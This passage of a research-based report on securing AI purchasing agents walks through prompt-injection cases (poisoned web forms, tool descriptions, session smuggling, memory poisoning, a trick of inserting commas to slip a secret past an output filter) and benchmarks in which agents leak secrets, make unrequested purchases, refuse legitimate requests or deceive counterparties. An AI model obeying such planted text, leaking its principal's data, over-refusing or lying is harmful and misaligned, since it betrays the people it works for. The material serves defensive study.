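There is better evidence that such attacks affect business software in use. In July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw, named ForcedLeak, had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected customers who used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns web forms into sales enquiries. An outsider could put instructions in the form that could make an agent send out confidential customer records when it later processed the enquiry. The seller is the victim, and the attacker only has to pose as a potential buyer. A sales department can't refuse to read enquiries from strangers, because its job is to find new customers.

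Salesforce's patch stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to a company statement quoted by Salesforce Ben. Hostile content could still reach the agents, since they had to read what strangers wrote. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), an incident summary from April, described further flaws that let attackers extract company data through public forms. The security company Capsule had found them in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both vendors had patched them, so Salesforce had to fix the same general weakness at least twice in about a year. Researchers showed that these attacks were possible, but the reports do not describe any known thefts.

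A seller can use ordinary software to check the fields of a form, restricting a quantity to a number and a country to a list. If the form also needs a free-text box, the seller can have one agent read the text without access to other customers' records and pass only a few checked values to a second agent that has access.

A warning in the agent's own instructions is a much weaker safeguard. Qiao and colleagues hid a command in a web page and asked an agent running on a small model to summarise the page. Without a safeguard, the command changed the agent's behaviour in 90% of 50 trials. With an instruction about what not to do, the command succeeded in every trial. Adding a specific step for the agent to take in response reduced the success rate to 4%, but the test covered only one simple kind of command.

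### Messages within a continuing session

A supplier can also spread an attack over a conversation, so that no single message looks dangerous. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this over A2A and called it agent session smuggling. The target, a financial assistant with access to a user's investment portfolio, consulted a research assistant that another party controlled.

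In one demonstration, the user looked up the portfolio and then asked for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions instead of just returning a summary. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing the earlier conversation, its own instructions and a list of its tools. Then the research assistant delivered the briefing. The activity log has 17 entries between the request and the final answer, but an ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the answer.

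In the other demonstration, the research assistant added requirements to the same kind of news request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker needed to know that the financial assistant had a share-buying tool, which it could have learned from the leaked list. A supplier could likewise first find out which tools the purchasing agent has and then get the agent to use them.

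In both cases, the agent wrongly treated a message as part of the task because it arrived while the task was open. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself. Any protocol that lets two agents hold a long conversation carries the same risk. The team had not seen the attack in real use and gave no success rates, so the demonstrations show only that it can work.

Sellers' agents also hold long conversations with strangers. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security company Tenable, demonstrates a simple injection that made an agent reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0. The same weakness led to both the disclosure and the free booking.

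Unit 42 suggests comparing each incoming request with a record of the original task and ending the conversation if the two diverge. That should catch a share purchase in the middle of a news request, but it is less useful against a lamp supplier whose prying questions are all on topic. Its other main proposal is to require approval for important actions through a separate channel that the model cannot influence, such as a notification on a manager's phone. This would protect the €1.2 million order but not the €120 ceiling, which can leak in an ordinary reply.

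The hotel group could also check outgoing messages, but a simple search for the secret is easy to get round. Qiao and colleagues gave an agent a four-digit code and blocked every reply that contained it. They asked the agent to repeat its instructions with a comma after each digit, and the code got through in all five attempts. A price ceiling is even harder to block, because a supplier can work it out from an answer such as "that is about a tenth over our limit".

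### Tool results

The purchasing agent uses tools to search catalogues, check stock and track deliveries. It tends to treat these tools as its own, but the supplier may run the catalogue and the carrier may run the tracking service. The agent wrongly trusts the results because it requested them.

Hostile content can arrive in a tool's description as well as in its results. The agent reads the description before making a request, to learn what the tool does and what information to send it. The most common combination that Truong-Le and colleagues list was hostile content in a tool description that took effect when the agent chose or used the tool. It appeared in 33 attacks, compared with 18 in which hostile content in a tool's output took effect as soon as the agent read it. These counts reflect what researchers have chosen to study, and criminals may use a different mix. A poisoned description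 can also leak data by itself. Unit 42 notes that an attacker can add an input to a tool, such as the conversation history, which the agent then fills in. A catalogue search with an input for "comparable offers received" could collect the rival quotes from the hotel group's agent.

A tool can also change after the hotel group has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. The supplier's catalogue service could work normally during a trial and start returning instructions six months later. Software can catch changes to the tool's description fairly simply, by storing a hash of the approved version and suspending the tool if the description no longer matches. The tool's results change all the time, so the software has to check their form instead. It can reject any result with an unexpected field, a price that is not a number or a product code that contains a paragraph of text.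 Neither check would detect a false stock level in the correct field.

When a seller makes tools available to buyers, the seller is at risk. Louck found that the Python sample of an AP2 merchant answered requests without checking who had sent them. A shop that copied this sample into its own system would let anyone use tools meant for authorised agents.

### Payment details

Payment details are usually short, typed fields with little room for a planted command, but an attacker only needs to change the account number that the agent trusts as the supplier's.

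In CoralOS, hostile content can enter a transaction before any model is involved. When one server hires an agent from another, it asks the other server for a payment address and writes the answer directly into an escrow, an account that holds the money until the conditions for its release are met. Louck ran this part of the code against a hostile server, and it accepted the attacker's address as the payee. The test did not include a real transfer. A supplier may name its own account, so this flaw does most damage when an intruder has taken over an honest supplier's server.

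Louck also combined it with two other flaws in a single run. A fake marketplace supplied a poisoned description of a payment service. The attacker took the new agent's access code from the server logs within 138 milliseconds, and the payment address then pointed to the attacker. None of the flaws would have looked so serious alone. Fixing the address check would have protected the payment but not the conversation, which the attacker could already read.

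The check belongs just before payment, in conventional software that compares the account with the one recorded when the hotel group approved the supplier. If the account has changed, a person can call the supplier on a number already on file, not one from the message announcing the change. The check is still needed when mandates are signed, since Louck found that AP2's specification leaves restrictions on the payee unenforced.

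### Stored memory and onward messages

An attack can outlast the conversation that delivered it. Agents often save notes, such as a supplier's usual delivery time or the terms of the last order. When the purchasing agent reads such a note months later, it may treat the note as its own conclusion, even if the supplier wrote the text. Models infer the source of a text largely from its style, so a supplier's text written in the agent's style would be hard for the agent to tell from its own notes.

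A stored attack can also arrive in pieces. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning from Palo Alto Networks that fragments that look harmless individually can enter an agent's memory at different times and later combine into instructions. A filter that scans each message on arrival could let them all through. Truong-Le and colleagues found that 31 of 34 attacks on memory and document stores took effect only when the agent retrieved the content, so a test that ended with the first conversation would have missed those 31.

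Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that injections increasingly resemble malware because they can persist and spread. They divide an attack into seven stages, from entering the context to achieving the final goal, with persistence in memory and movement to other systems in between. They examined 36 studies and incidents, but the paper gives the number that went through at least four stages as 21 in one place and 15 in another.

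The hotel group can limit the damage by storing the source and date of every note and keeping each supplier's notes separate. The lamp supplier's text then can't influence a negotiation over carpets, and the hotel group can delete everything from a supplier that turns out to be hostile. Researchers have proposed few other ways to clean up after an attack. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repair a compromised system and 2 support recovery after an incident.

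Content can also move between organisations. Suppose the lamp supplier's installation guide contains hidden instructions, and the hotel group's purchasing agent forwards the guide to an electrician's agent. The electrician has never dealt with the supplier but trusts the hotel group as a good customer. The message carries the hotel group's genuine signature, so it would pass a check on the sender. A check on outgoing files would protect the electrician, and a record of each file's original author would let the electrician's agent treat the guide as text from a stranger.

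On the social network Moltbook, many owners' agents read one another's messages. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an assistant program that fetches new posts without the owner asking, typically every 30 minutes to four hours, according to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*. The program has no check that separates the owner's instructions from those in the posts. A purchasing agent that monitors an inbox or a supplier's price list overnight would be exposed in much the same way.

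*Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reports 506 attempted prompt injection attacks aimed at AI readers, whether or not they succeeded, among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments collected over 72 hours in January 2026. That is about one for every 45 items. A single actor produced 61% of one type of attempt, so the total reflects a few determined attackers more than the average member. Some of those attackers may have been people, since Riegler describes humans manipulating the bots, as well as bots manipulating each other, in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*.

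Researchers at Zenity Labs published posts with links on Moltbook and recorded visits from agents in several parts of the world. Opening a link is much less serious than revealing a price ceiling, but the visits show that agents will act on a stranger's post without a request from their owners. Moltbook is an extreme case because it has little moderation and no contracts between members. A supplier network with known members should attract fewer attacks, but its agents would hold more worth stealing.

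### Harm by entry point

Almost every entry point can lead to both kinds of harm, so a company that guards its payments closely may still leak secrets through the same channel. Where the table names a source, researchers demonstrated the attack or reported it in a real product. The other entries are possible consequences for the lamp purchase.

| Entry point | Over-disclosure | Over-release |
|---|---|---|
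| Agent cards and registries | Customer's name, travel dates and payment card (Keysight) | Payment directed to an account named in a false service description (Louck) |
| Catalogues, quotes and documents | Customer records, after an agent reads a web form (The Hacker News) | An order that accepts an exclusivity clause |
| Messages within a session | Earlier conversation, instructions and list of tools (Unit 42) | Purchase of ten shares the user had not requested (Unit 42) |
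| Tool results and descriptions | Rival quotes, entered in a supplier's search form | An order based on a false stock level |
| Payment details | Bank details, sent to a false "account verification" service | Escrow that names the attacker as payee (Louck) |
| Stored memory and onward messages | One supplier's prices, revealed to another months later | Repeated payments under a false note of approval |

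## Disclosing more than intended

A purchasing agent must share some facts to buy anything, so preventing over-disclosure means controlling which facts it shares, with whom and in how much detail. An agent can disclose too much even when no one is attacking it. In the Salesforce-led study, a vendor's agent told a client something its principal wanted to keep confidential.

### Judging a disclosure by its setting

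Many tests of what AI agents disclose rely on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), whether a disclosure is acceptable under this theory depends on the context, the roles of the sender and recipient, and the norms for passing on that kind of information. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness without losing privacy, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer.

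The hotel group's finance department should know about the €120 ceiling, but the agent should keep it from the supplier. Of the suppliers, only the chosen one needs the delivery address. A rival's quote of €104 can go to the manager who approves the purchase. Showing it to the lamp supplier might get the hotel group a better price, but the rival may have quoted in confidence, so the agent could break a norm while serving its principal well.

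Contextual integrity is less helpful where the norms are unsettled. Some buyers state their budget at the start to save time and others never do, so the agent can't infer from custom alone whether the ceiling is secret. Over-disclosure therefore also covers anything the principal does not want shared, and the hotel group has to tell its agent what that includes.

### What ConVerse measured

Gomaa and colleagues designed ConVerse, their benchmark of 864 attacks, to test whether agents can make these distinctions. They sort the data an agent holds into three classes, each of which has an equivalent in the lamp purchase:

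| Class of data | Example in ConVerse | In the lamp purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The user's employer, when planning a holiday | Hotel staff's salaries |
| Related but private | The dates of past trips, when planning a new one | The €120 ceiling |
| Useful once made less specific | An itemised list of possessions, when an insurer needs only a range of values | The date the hotels open, when the supplier needs only a delivery deadline |

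Data in the last class is the hardest to handle, because the agent has to share something but leave out the details. Blocking whole documents would not help, since one document often contains all three classes. In one test email, a woman tells her partner about her father's promotion, a fertility appointment and their need for two or three bedrooms. An estate agent needs to know only how many bedrooms the couple needs and whether they can pay the closing costs.

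The benchmark has 12 fictional users, four each in travel planning, property buying and insurance. The assistant can search a user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records while it talks to an external agent that sells services. In the 611 privacy attacks, the external agent asks for a particular piece of information and gives a plausible reason. The attack succeeds if GPT-5 judges that the assistant's replies contain details the researchers had marked as private. In the 253 security attacks, the external agent tries to sell the user something unsuitable, or to get the assistant to cancel existing plans or send damaging emails.

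All seven models, which date from 2025 or earlier, took the travel tests:

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
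| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

The completion figures come from the privacy tests. Only four of the models ran in all three domains, and their average rates ranged from 37.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 84.7% (GPT-5) for privacy attacks and from 10.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 60.4% (GPT-5) for security attacks. The paper's headline ranges, 37% to 88% for privacy and 2% to 60% for security, mix these averages with the travel results, so neither range comes from a single set of tests.

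The more closely a fact was related to the task, the more often Claude Sonnet 4 leaked it. In the property and insurance tests, it leaked unrelated data in 58% to 72% of attacks, related but private data in 78% to 83%, and details it should have made less specific in 91% to 94%. Health data leaked in 96% of attacks when the subject was insurance and in about half when it was property, although the property figure rests on few cases. The model seems to have treated a fact's relevance as permission to share it, which is a bad sign for the lamp purchase because the ceiling and the rival quotes are directly relevant to a price negotiation.

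Gomaa and colleagues also read seven of the successful attacks closely. The external agent usually made its improper request in the second or third turn, after some useful suggestions, and often called it "standard protocol". The assistants never asked for proof that the requirement existed. One external agent asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant listed the dates, prices and shops, when it could have replied only that the user owned climbing and diving equipment.

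The security attacks used similar pretexts. One user asked for help scheduling a house purchase without affecting work commitments, but the assistant cancelled the user's performance review because the external agent said those days had to be free. Upselling, the attack most like ordinary selling, succeeded against GPT-5 in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the domain.

### Whether more capable models leak more

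Gomaa and colleagues found that the models that produced the best plans also gave away the most information, and concluded that more capable models leak more. This may be partly because a model that completes less of a plan has fewer occasions to share anything, and Claude Haiku 3.5 completed only about two-thirds of each plan. Leakage also varied widely among the models that finished their plans. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost the same share of the travel plan, but GPT-5 leaked in 88.5% of attacks and Sonnet 4 in 55.8%.

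Results from 2026 don't show a consistent link either. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as bargaining and travel booking, in which agents for different owners had to cooperate without crossing each other's boundaries. Claude Opus 4.7 performed best overall on the tasks and was also the most resistant to attack. However, the resistance score combines privacy with three other kinds of harm, so it is only weak evidence about leaks.

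Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, directly measured how often agents leak a reservation price. In 1,764 scenarios, an agent negotiates for one person over matters such as refunds, rent or a used bicycle, with instructions that include a limit it must not go beyond. The 17 open-weight models tested stated this limit to the other side in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Larger Gemma 4 models leaked it less often, from 32% for the smallest to 6% for the largest. The Qwen3.5 models showed no such pattern, and the effect of size was not statistically significant in either family. The smallest Qwen model leaked its limit in only 2% of negotiations but accepted a deal worse than the limit in 26%.

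Reasoning before a reply may make leaks more likely. *Loose Lips* (2026) used 4,410 dialogues between two agents to compare models that reason first with models that don't, and the reasoning models consistently leaked more. Their leakage also rose by up to three times as conversations went from one turn to six. The dialogues were based on only ten fictional people, and all seven models were open-weight.

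So a company can't use an agent's capability to predict how much it will leak. The company has to test the agent with the kinds of secrets it will actually hold, in conversations as long as the real ones. None of these studies tested the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Secrets that no single message contains

A longer conversation gives the other side more chances to ask for a secret. It can also reveal a secret that the agent never states. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish two ways this happens. Several answers can together reveal the secret, or the other side can infer it from a single response that does not contain it.

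Suppose the lamp supplier learns that the hotel group wants 10,000 lamps, that it has €1.5 million for lamps and installation together, and that the electrician charges €30 a lamp. The supplier can then work out that installation will cost €300,000, which leaves €1.2 million for the lamps, or €120 each. The quantity was in the first enquiry. The hotel group might reveal its budget when the supplier asks whether to include installation in its quote. The electrician's agent might tell the supplier the electrician's price, in which case the hotel group would have no record that the supplier knew it.

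A seller can infer a buyer's private information from the purchasing agent's offers, even if the agent answers no questions. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of a buyer whose agent offers $2,600 for health insurance, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases are $250 and then $100. If they keep shrinking in the same proportion, the offers will level off at about $3,017, close to the buyer's secret budget of $3,000.

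Rani studies agents that raise their offers by a fixed rule:

$$o_t = o_1 + (\theta - o_1)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $o_1$ is the opening offer, $o_t$ is the offer in round $t$, $\theta$ is the secret limit, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the agent concedes. Suppose the purchasing agent opens at €90 and moves steadily ($\alpha = 1$) over ten rounds. In round five it offers €105. A supplier that knows the rule can calculate that the €15 increase is half the distance from the opening offer to the limit, so the limit is €120.

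A supplier that doesn't know the rule can learn it from past negotiations. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three standard prediction programs on the offers and their timing. The programs estimated the budget to within about $300 in 82% to 83% of new cases, compared with about 10% for a program that always guessed the average. The simulated buyers followed the rule exactly, whereas a language model would probably be less regular, making its budget harder to infer. Still, negotiators normally try to infer the other side's limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, instructs agents to infer the counterpart's reservation value from its offers, timing and messages.

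Adding random variation to the offers cut the programs' success rate to between 33% and 40%. It also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%. Rani reports that buyers did about as well as before, but the measure wrongly scores a final price closer to the budget as better, when a buyer wants a price further below it. It is therefore unclear whether the variation would save the hotel group any money.

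Timing and refusals can also reveal information. A slow reply may mean that a manager had to approve the price. If the agent says "no" when asked whether its ceiling is above €150, and "no" again for €130, but declines to answer for €115, the supplier can guess that the ceiling is above €115. To prevent this, the agent would have to decline all such questions, including those it could safely answer. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, also recommend keeping refusals vague. "I can't discuss that" reveals less than "I can't share their medical history", which confirms there is a medical history to protect.

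Checking each outgoing message for secrets would miss all of this, because neither "€105 a lamp" nor "10,000 lamps" contains one. A better check would keep a record of everything the supplier has been told and look at what those messages reveal together. That could catch the total budget before it went out, but it would not account for what the electrician had said. It also could not stop the supplier from inferring the agent's limit from its offers, because a buyer has to make offers. To hide its limit, the agent would have to bargain differently.

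### What a leaked ceiling costs

If a leaked ceiling raises the price from €100 to €119 per lamp, the hotel group loses €190,000 on its 10,000 lamps, and a control that checks only the spending limit would not detect the loss.

This assumes that the supplier makes full use of what it learns. The scripted counterparty in Liu's benchmark does so: once an agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. A simple rule-based agent that never disclosed anything obtained an average of 70% of the best possible gain. Adding one sentence that stated its limit reduced this to zero. When Liu added such a sentence to the first message of two language-model agents, the gain fell by 30 to 32 percentage points in the cases where the original agent had kept its limit secret and both versions reached a deal.

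An agent can reveal its limit while trying to sound firm. In one of Liu's scenarios, an internet provider had offered a customer's agent a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 and threatened a formal complaint if the two sides could not agree "at or above $145". The provider then knew the customer's limit, and the deal closed at $145.

Counterparties that run on language models often fail to exploit knowledge of the other side's reservation price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of the same model bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. Both sides named a price in each round, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price met or exceeded the seller's. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price or only the range it came from.

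In these experiments, when the seller knew both reservation prices and the buyer knew only its own, the buyer received 58% to 70% of the gain, depending on the model. That was 15 to 18 percentage points more than when neither side knew the other's limit. Standard bargaining theory instead predicts that the better-informed side will take most of the gain. For the lamps, the buyer's share in these experiments would mean a price of roughly €92 to €97, so the leak would have saved the hotel group money.

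The likely reason is that lacking information made agents bolder. The uninformed agent opened with a price the other side could not accept about two-thirds of the time, which agents with full information rarely did. The informed agent made a more moderate opening offer and conceded more, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible and settled for one.

The informed agents got the worse price even though they misled their counterparts. A judging model rated their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a seller whose lowest price was $1.29 described $1.95 as fair. The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, slightly on the trusting side of the scale's midpoint.

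The hotel group should not rely on this, because the same model played both sides, the goods cost a few dollars, and nobody had built the agents to exploit a known limit. A supplier could exploit one with a few lines of ordinary software, as Liu did, or have a salesperson read the conversation and set the price. The €190,000 is close to the most the leak could cost, and a supplier with €1.2 million at stake has good reason to try for it.

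### Protecting secrets without refusing everything

An agent can avoid leaks by refusing nearly every request, but then it is of little use to its own principal. Li and Shi built PrincipalBench to measure both problems. Its 75 test conversations cover six kinds of failure:

- **Leakage:** the agent states a fact it should withhold.
- **Capitulation:** it gives up its principal's position under pressure.
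- **Posture:** it signals weakness, for example by describing a seller as "pretty motivated".
- **Authoring:** it puts the secret into a document, such as a sales listing.
- **Moderation:** it reveals someone else's confidential information.
- **Over-refusal:** it turns down a legitimate request, often from its own principal.

Li and Shi ran 13 models through 36 of the conversations with three different sets of instructions. Nine of the models failed in less than 20% of runs. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%, and one other model was in between. The three worst models leaked very little:

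| Group | Leaked a secret | Refused a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Nine better models | 12% | 14% |
| Three worst models | 3% | 67% |

On new conversations, which the researchers wrote later, the better models leaked more often (18%) and the worst refused even more (82%).

GPT-5 is one of the models that refused too much in PrincipalBench, yet it leaked more than any other model in ConVerse. The difference probably comes from the instructions. In PrincipalBench, the agent's briefing names the facts to withhold, whereas in ConVerse the assistant had to work out what was private. If this is right, a hotel group that lists its secrets will get better protection from such a model, but the agent may refuse to summarise the staff's own notes for them.

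More elaborate instructions had mixed effects. Li and Shi wrote seven rules, including one to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger and another to keep public offers strictly inside the private limit. In one comparison, the rules cut the failure rate of Qwen3-32B from 25% to 12%, but they made the three worst models refuse even more. The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the stranger in nine of 12 tests designed to provoke that error. Labelling each message with its reader, either the principal or a third party, reduced the errors to three.

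Training small models to imitate a larger one that followed the rules also gave uncertain results. An 8-billion-parameter model's average number of failures in 108 runs fell from 47.8 to 39.2, but the improvement almost disappeared when a second judging model scored the same conversations. Repeating the training, adding data and using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, all failed to produce a model with both few leaks and few refusals. Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off between leaks and refusals is structural, but small models and a few training methods are limited evidence for that.

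They also cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.8's predecessor in business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had more success with training. Their LoyalAgent-Bench contains 10,298 examples in six domains. Half of the domains, including bargaining, test whether the agent gives away information the other side could exploit. The others test whether manipulated evidence changes its decisions. To measure leaks, a second model reads the agent's reply without seeing its secrets and tries to reconstruct them. A judge then scores how much of each secret it recovered:

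$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ runs from 1 for a minor secret to 3 for a serious one, and $s_i$ runs from 0 for nothing recovered to 1 for full recovery. Suppose the purchasing agent's reply reveals the ceiling completely ($w = 3$, $s = 1$), hints at the opening date ($w = 2$, $s = 0.33$) and reveals nothing about the rival quotes ($w = 3$, $s = 0$). Its leakage score is $3.66/8$, or about 46%. A score of 11% therefore refers to the weighted share of secret information recovered, not the share of conversations in which the agent leaked.

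The researchers trained three small models with reinforcement learning. The reward rose when a reply advanced the principal's task and fell when the opposing model could recover secrets from it.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
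| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | Not trained | 65.8% | Not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | Not trained | 65.0% | Not trained |

Leakage fell in all three models while their usefulness rose. The gains mostly held against an opposing model that was not used in training. The two large commercial models leaked much less than the untrained small ones, which is further evidence that capability does not cause leaks. But the benchmark scores each reply separately, so it would understate what a patient supplier could piece together over forty messages.

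The trained Qwen model also did better on PrincipalBench. It refused legitimate requests in 11.1% of runs, down from 41.7%, and its leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. So a model can become much less prone to refusal without leaking more, at least if it starts out refusing a lot. But the trained Qwen model's scores are only close to the average of Li and Shi's nine better models, and it is still far from eliminating both problems. When the trained models leaked, it was often because they added a supporting detail nobody had asked for.

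Huang and colleagues also checked whether their models had learned to lie instead of keeping quiet. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, with similar rates before and after training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues got a very different result when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model only to make money. As a seller, it raised prices by 35% to 47% of the available gain when it knew the buyer's limit, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. A supplier that trains its sales agent on profit alone could unintentionally produce one that lies to customers.

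## Releasing more money or authority than intended

A supplier that has learned the hotel group's ceiling benefits only when the purchasing agent pays, orders or promises something. Over-release occurs when the agent gives up more than its principal authorised or intended. An agent can respect every limit its principal set and still do something its principal never wanted.

### Three kinds of over-release

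| Kind | In the lamp purchase | Effect of a permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised act | The agent pays a bank account the hotel group never approved | Blocks the payment |
| Authorised but unwanted act | The agent pays €119 a lamp when the supplier would have accepted €100 | Allows the order |
| Promise without payment | The agent tells the supplier that the hotel group will buy from nobody else for two years | None |

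A permission check is ordinary software that compares a requested action with a set of rules and blocks the action if it breaks one. The €119 order breaks no rule, so the check allows it. The check examines only payments and orders, so it misses the promise, which the agent makes in a message.

The hotel group could add rules, such as a lower maximum price per lamp, but these help only with unwanted acts that someone has anticipated, and no fixed rule can make the agent get the best price available. Promises are harder to block because software would have to read every outgoing message and recognise a commitment. That probably takes a language model, which could be manipulated in the same ways as the agent. Whether an agent's promise binds the hotel group depends on the law of the country and on how much authority the agent appeared to have. The hotel group can reduce the risk by telling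 its suppliers in writing that only a signed purchase order binds it.

### How AP2 authorises a payment

AP2, the payment protocol that began at Google, puts the buyer's rules into signed mandates that other companies check. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible, so it counts every language model and every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. The protocol therefore focuses on limiting what a compromised agent could get other companies to accept.

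AP2 defines two roles besides the buyer's agent, the merchant and the credential provider (the buyer's bank or wallet). The merchant's payment processor collects the money, and the trusted surface is a screen where the user reads and approves what the agent proposes. No language model may operate this screen. The merchant and the payment companies may use language models to communicate, but they must check mandates with deterministic code.

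A closed mandate authorises one particular transaction. An open mandate sets limits on a transaction that the agent has yet to arrange. Either kind can cover the checkout or the payment. If the user is present at the end of the purchase, they see the final basket on the trusted surface and sign the closed mandates themselves. If the hotel group wants its agent to finish the purchase alone, the process has more steps, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out:

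1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, for 10,000 lamps with a given product code from any of three named suppliers, and an open payment mandate, for at most €1.2 million.
2. A manager at the hotel group reads both on the trusted surface, proves their identity and signs.
3. The agent negotiates, and the chosen supplier signs a statement of the final basket.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that basket, and signs them with its own key.
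5. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates against each other and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the supplier this token and both checkout mandates. The supplier checks them against the basket and the manager's limits, then starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

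Each signature fixes something different:

| Signed by | Document | What the signature fixes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Final basket | The goods and price the supplier has offered | The supplier, when the mandate comes back |
| Manager | Open mandates | The limits, and which agent may use them | Supplier for the checkout; credential provider and payment processor for the payment |
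| Purchasing agent | Closed mandates | One basket, under one set of limits | The same companies |
| Supplier and payment processor | Receipts | Whether they accepted a particular closed mandate | The purchasing agent, and anyone who settles a dispute |

The open mandates specify the agent's public key, which others use to verify the agent's signatures. A thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the matching private key. The open payment mandate also contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so an attacker can't use permission to spend €1.2 million on lamps to buy something else.

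The manager's signature may come from the company that provides the agent. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential for signing. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key after the user approves the mandate on screen. The provider must keep that key out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use it could set its own limits.

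A company or merchant that receives a limit it does not recognise must treat the limit as violated. This is the safe choice, but it slows the adoption of new limits. If the hotel group invented a limit on the price of each lamp, its orders would fail until its suppliers' software could evaluate the limit, unless the manager came back to approve each order in person.

EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is working on a similar problem. The framework it is developing would let the parties to a payment see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

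### A valid signature on the wrong purchase

A compromised agent can still influence a transaction before anyone signs. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a working AP2 shop with four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, one each for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the credential provider. Like other older papers, it uses AP2's earlier names for the mandates. An Intent Mandate corresponds roughly to today's open checkout mandate, and a Cart Mandate to the closed one. The Payment Mandate has kept its name.

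In every trial, the user asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. The researchers first ran ten trials with honest product descriptions, and the shopping agent never put an irrelevant product first. They then hid an instruction in one product's description to rank that product first, and the agent did so in all ten trials. In six of the ten, the ranking clearly contradicted something the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

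The researchers measured the agent's ranking, not completed purchases. They also built the version of AP2 in which the user approves the final basket, so a shopper who wanted a particular brand could have noticed the wrong shoes before paying. A shopper would find it much harder to notice that the agent had moved a better or cheaper pair down the list, because the basket shows only what the agent chose. The attack succeeded in all ten trials, which is consistent with any true success rate above about 74%. But the model is old, and newer ones resist planted commands far better, so the result is stronger evidence of a gap in AP2 than of how often the attack would work now.

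In a further ten trials, a malicious user tried to get the system to disclose other customers' stored details, and it did so twice. In one failure, the system accepted the user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking again. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires the credential provider to verify access to payment credentials with deterministic code, so an implementation that followed this rule should not let a model decide whether to grant access.

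Debi and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap between executing a transaction correctly and deciding on it correctly. A signature proves that the holder of a key approved a particular text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show why the agent chose a supplier or accepted a price. Suppose a planted instruction leads the purchasing agent to drop two cheaper suppliers and order from the third at €119 a lamp. Every check passes because the supplier signs a true statement of the basket, the agent signs mandates that match it, and the total is under €1.2 million. In a later dispute, the signatures would help the supplier show that the hotel group's agent had agreed.

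### How much the limits protect

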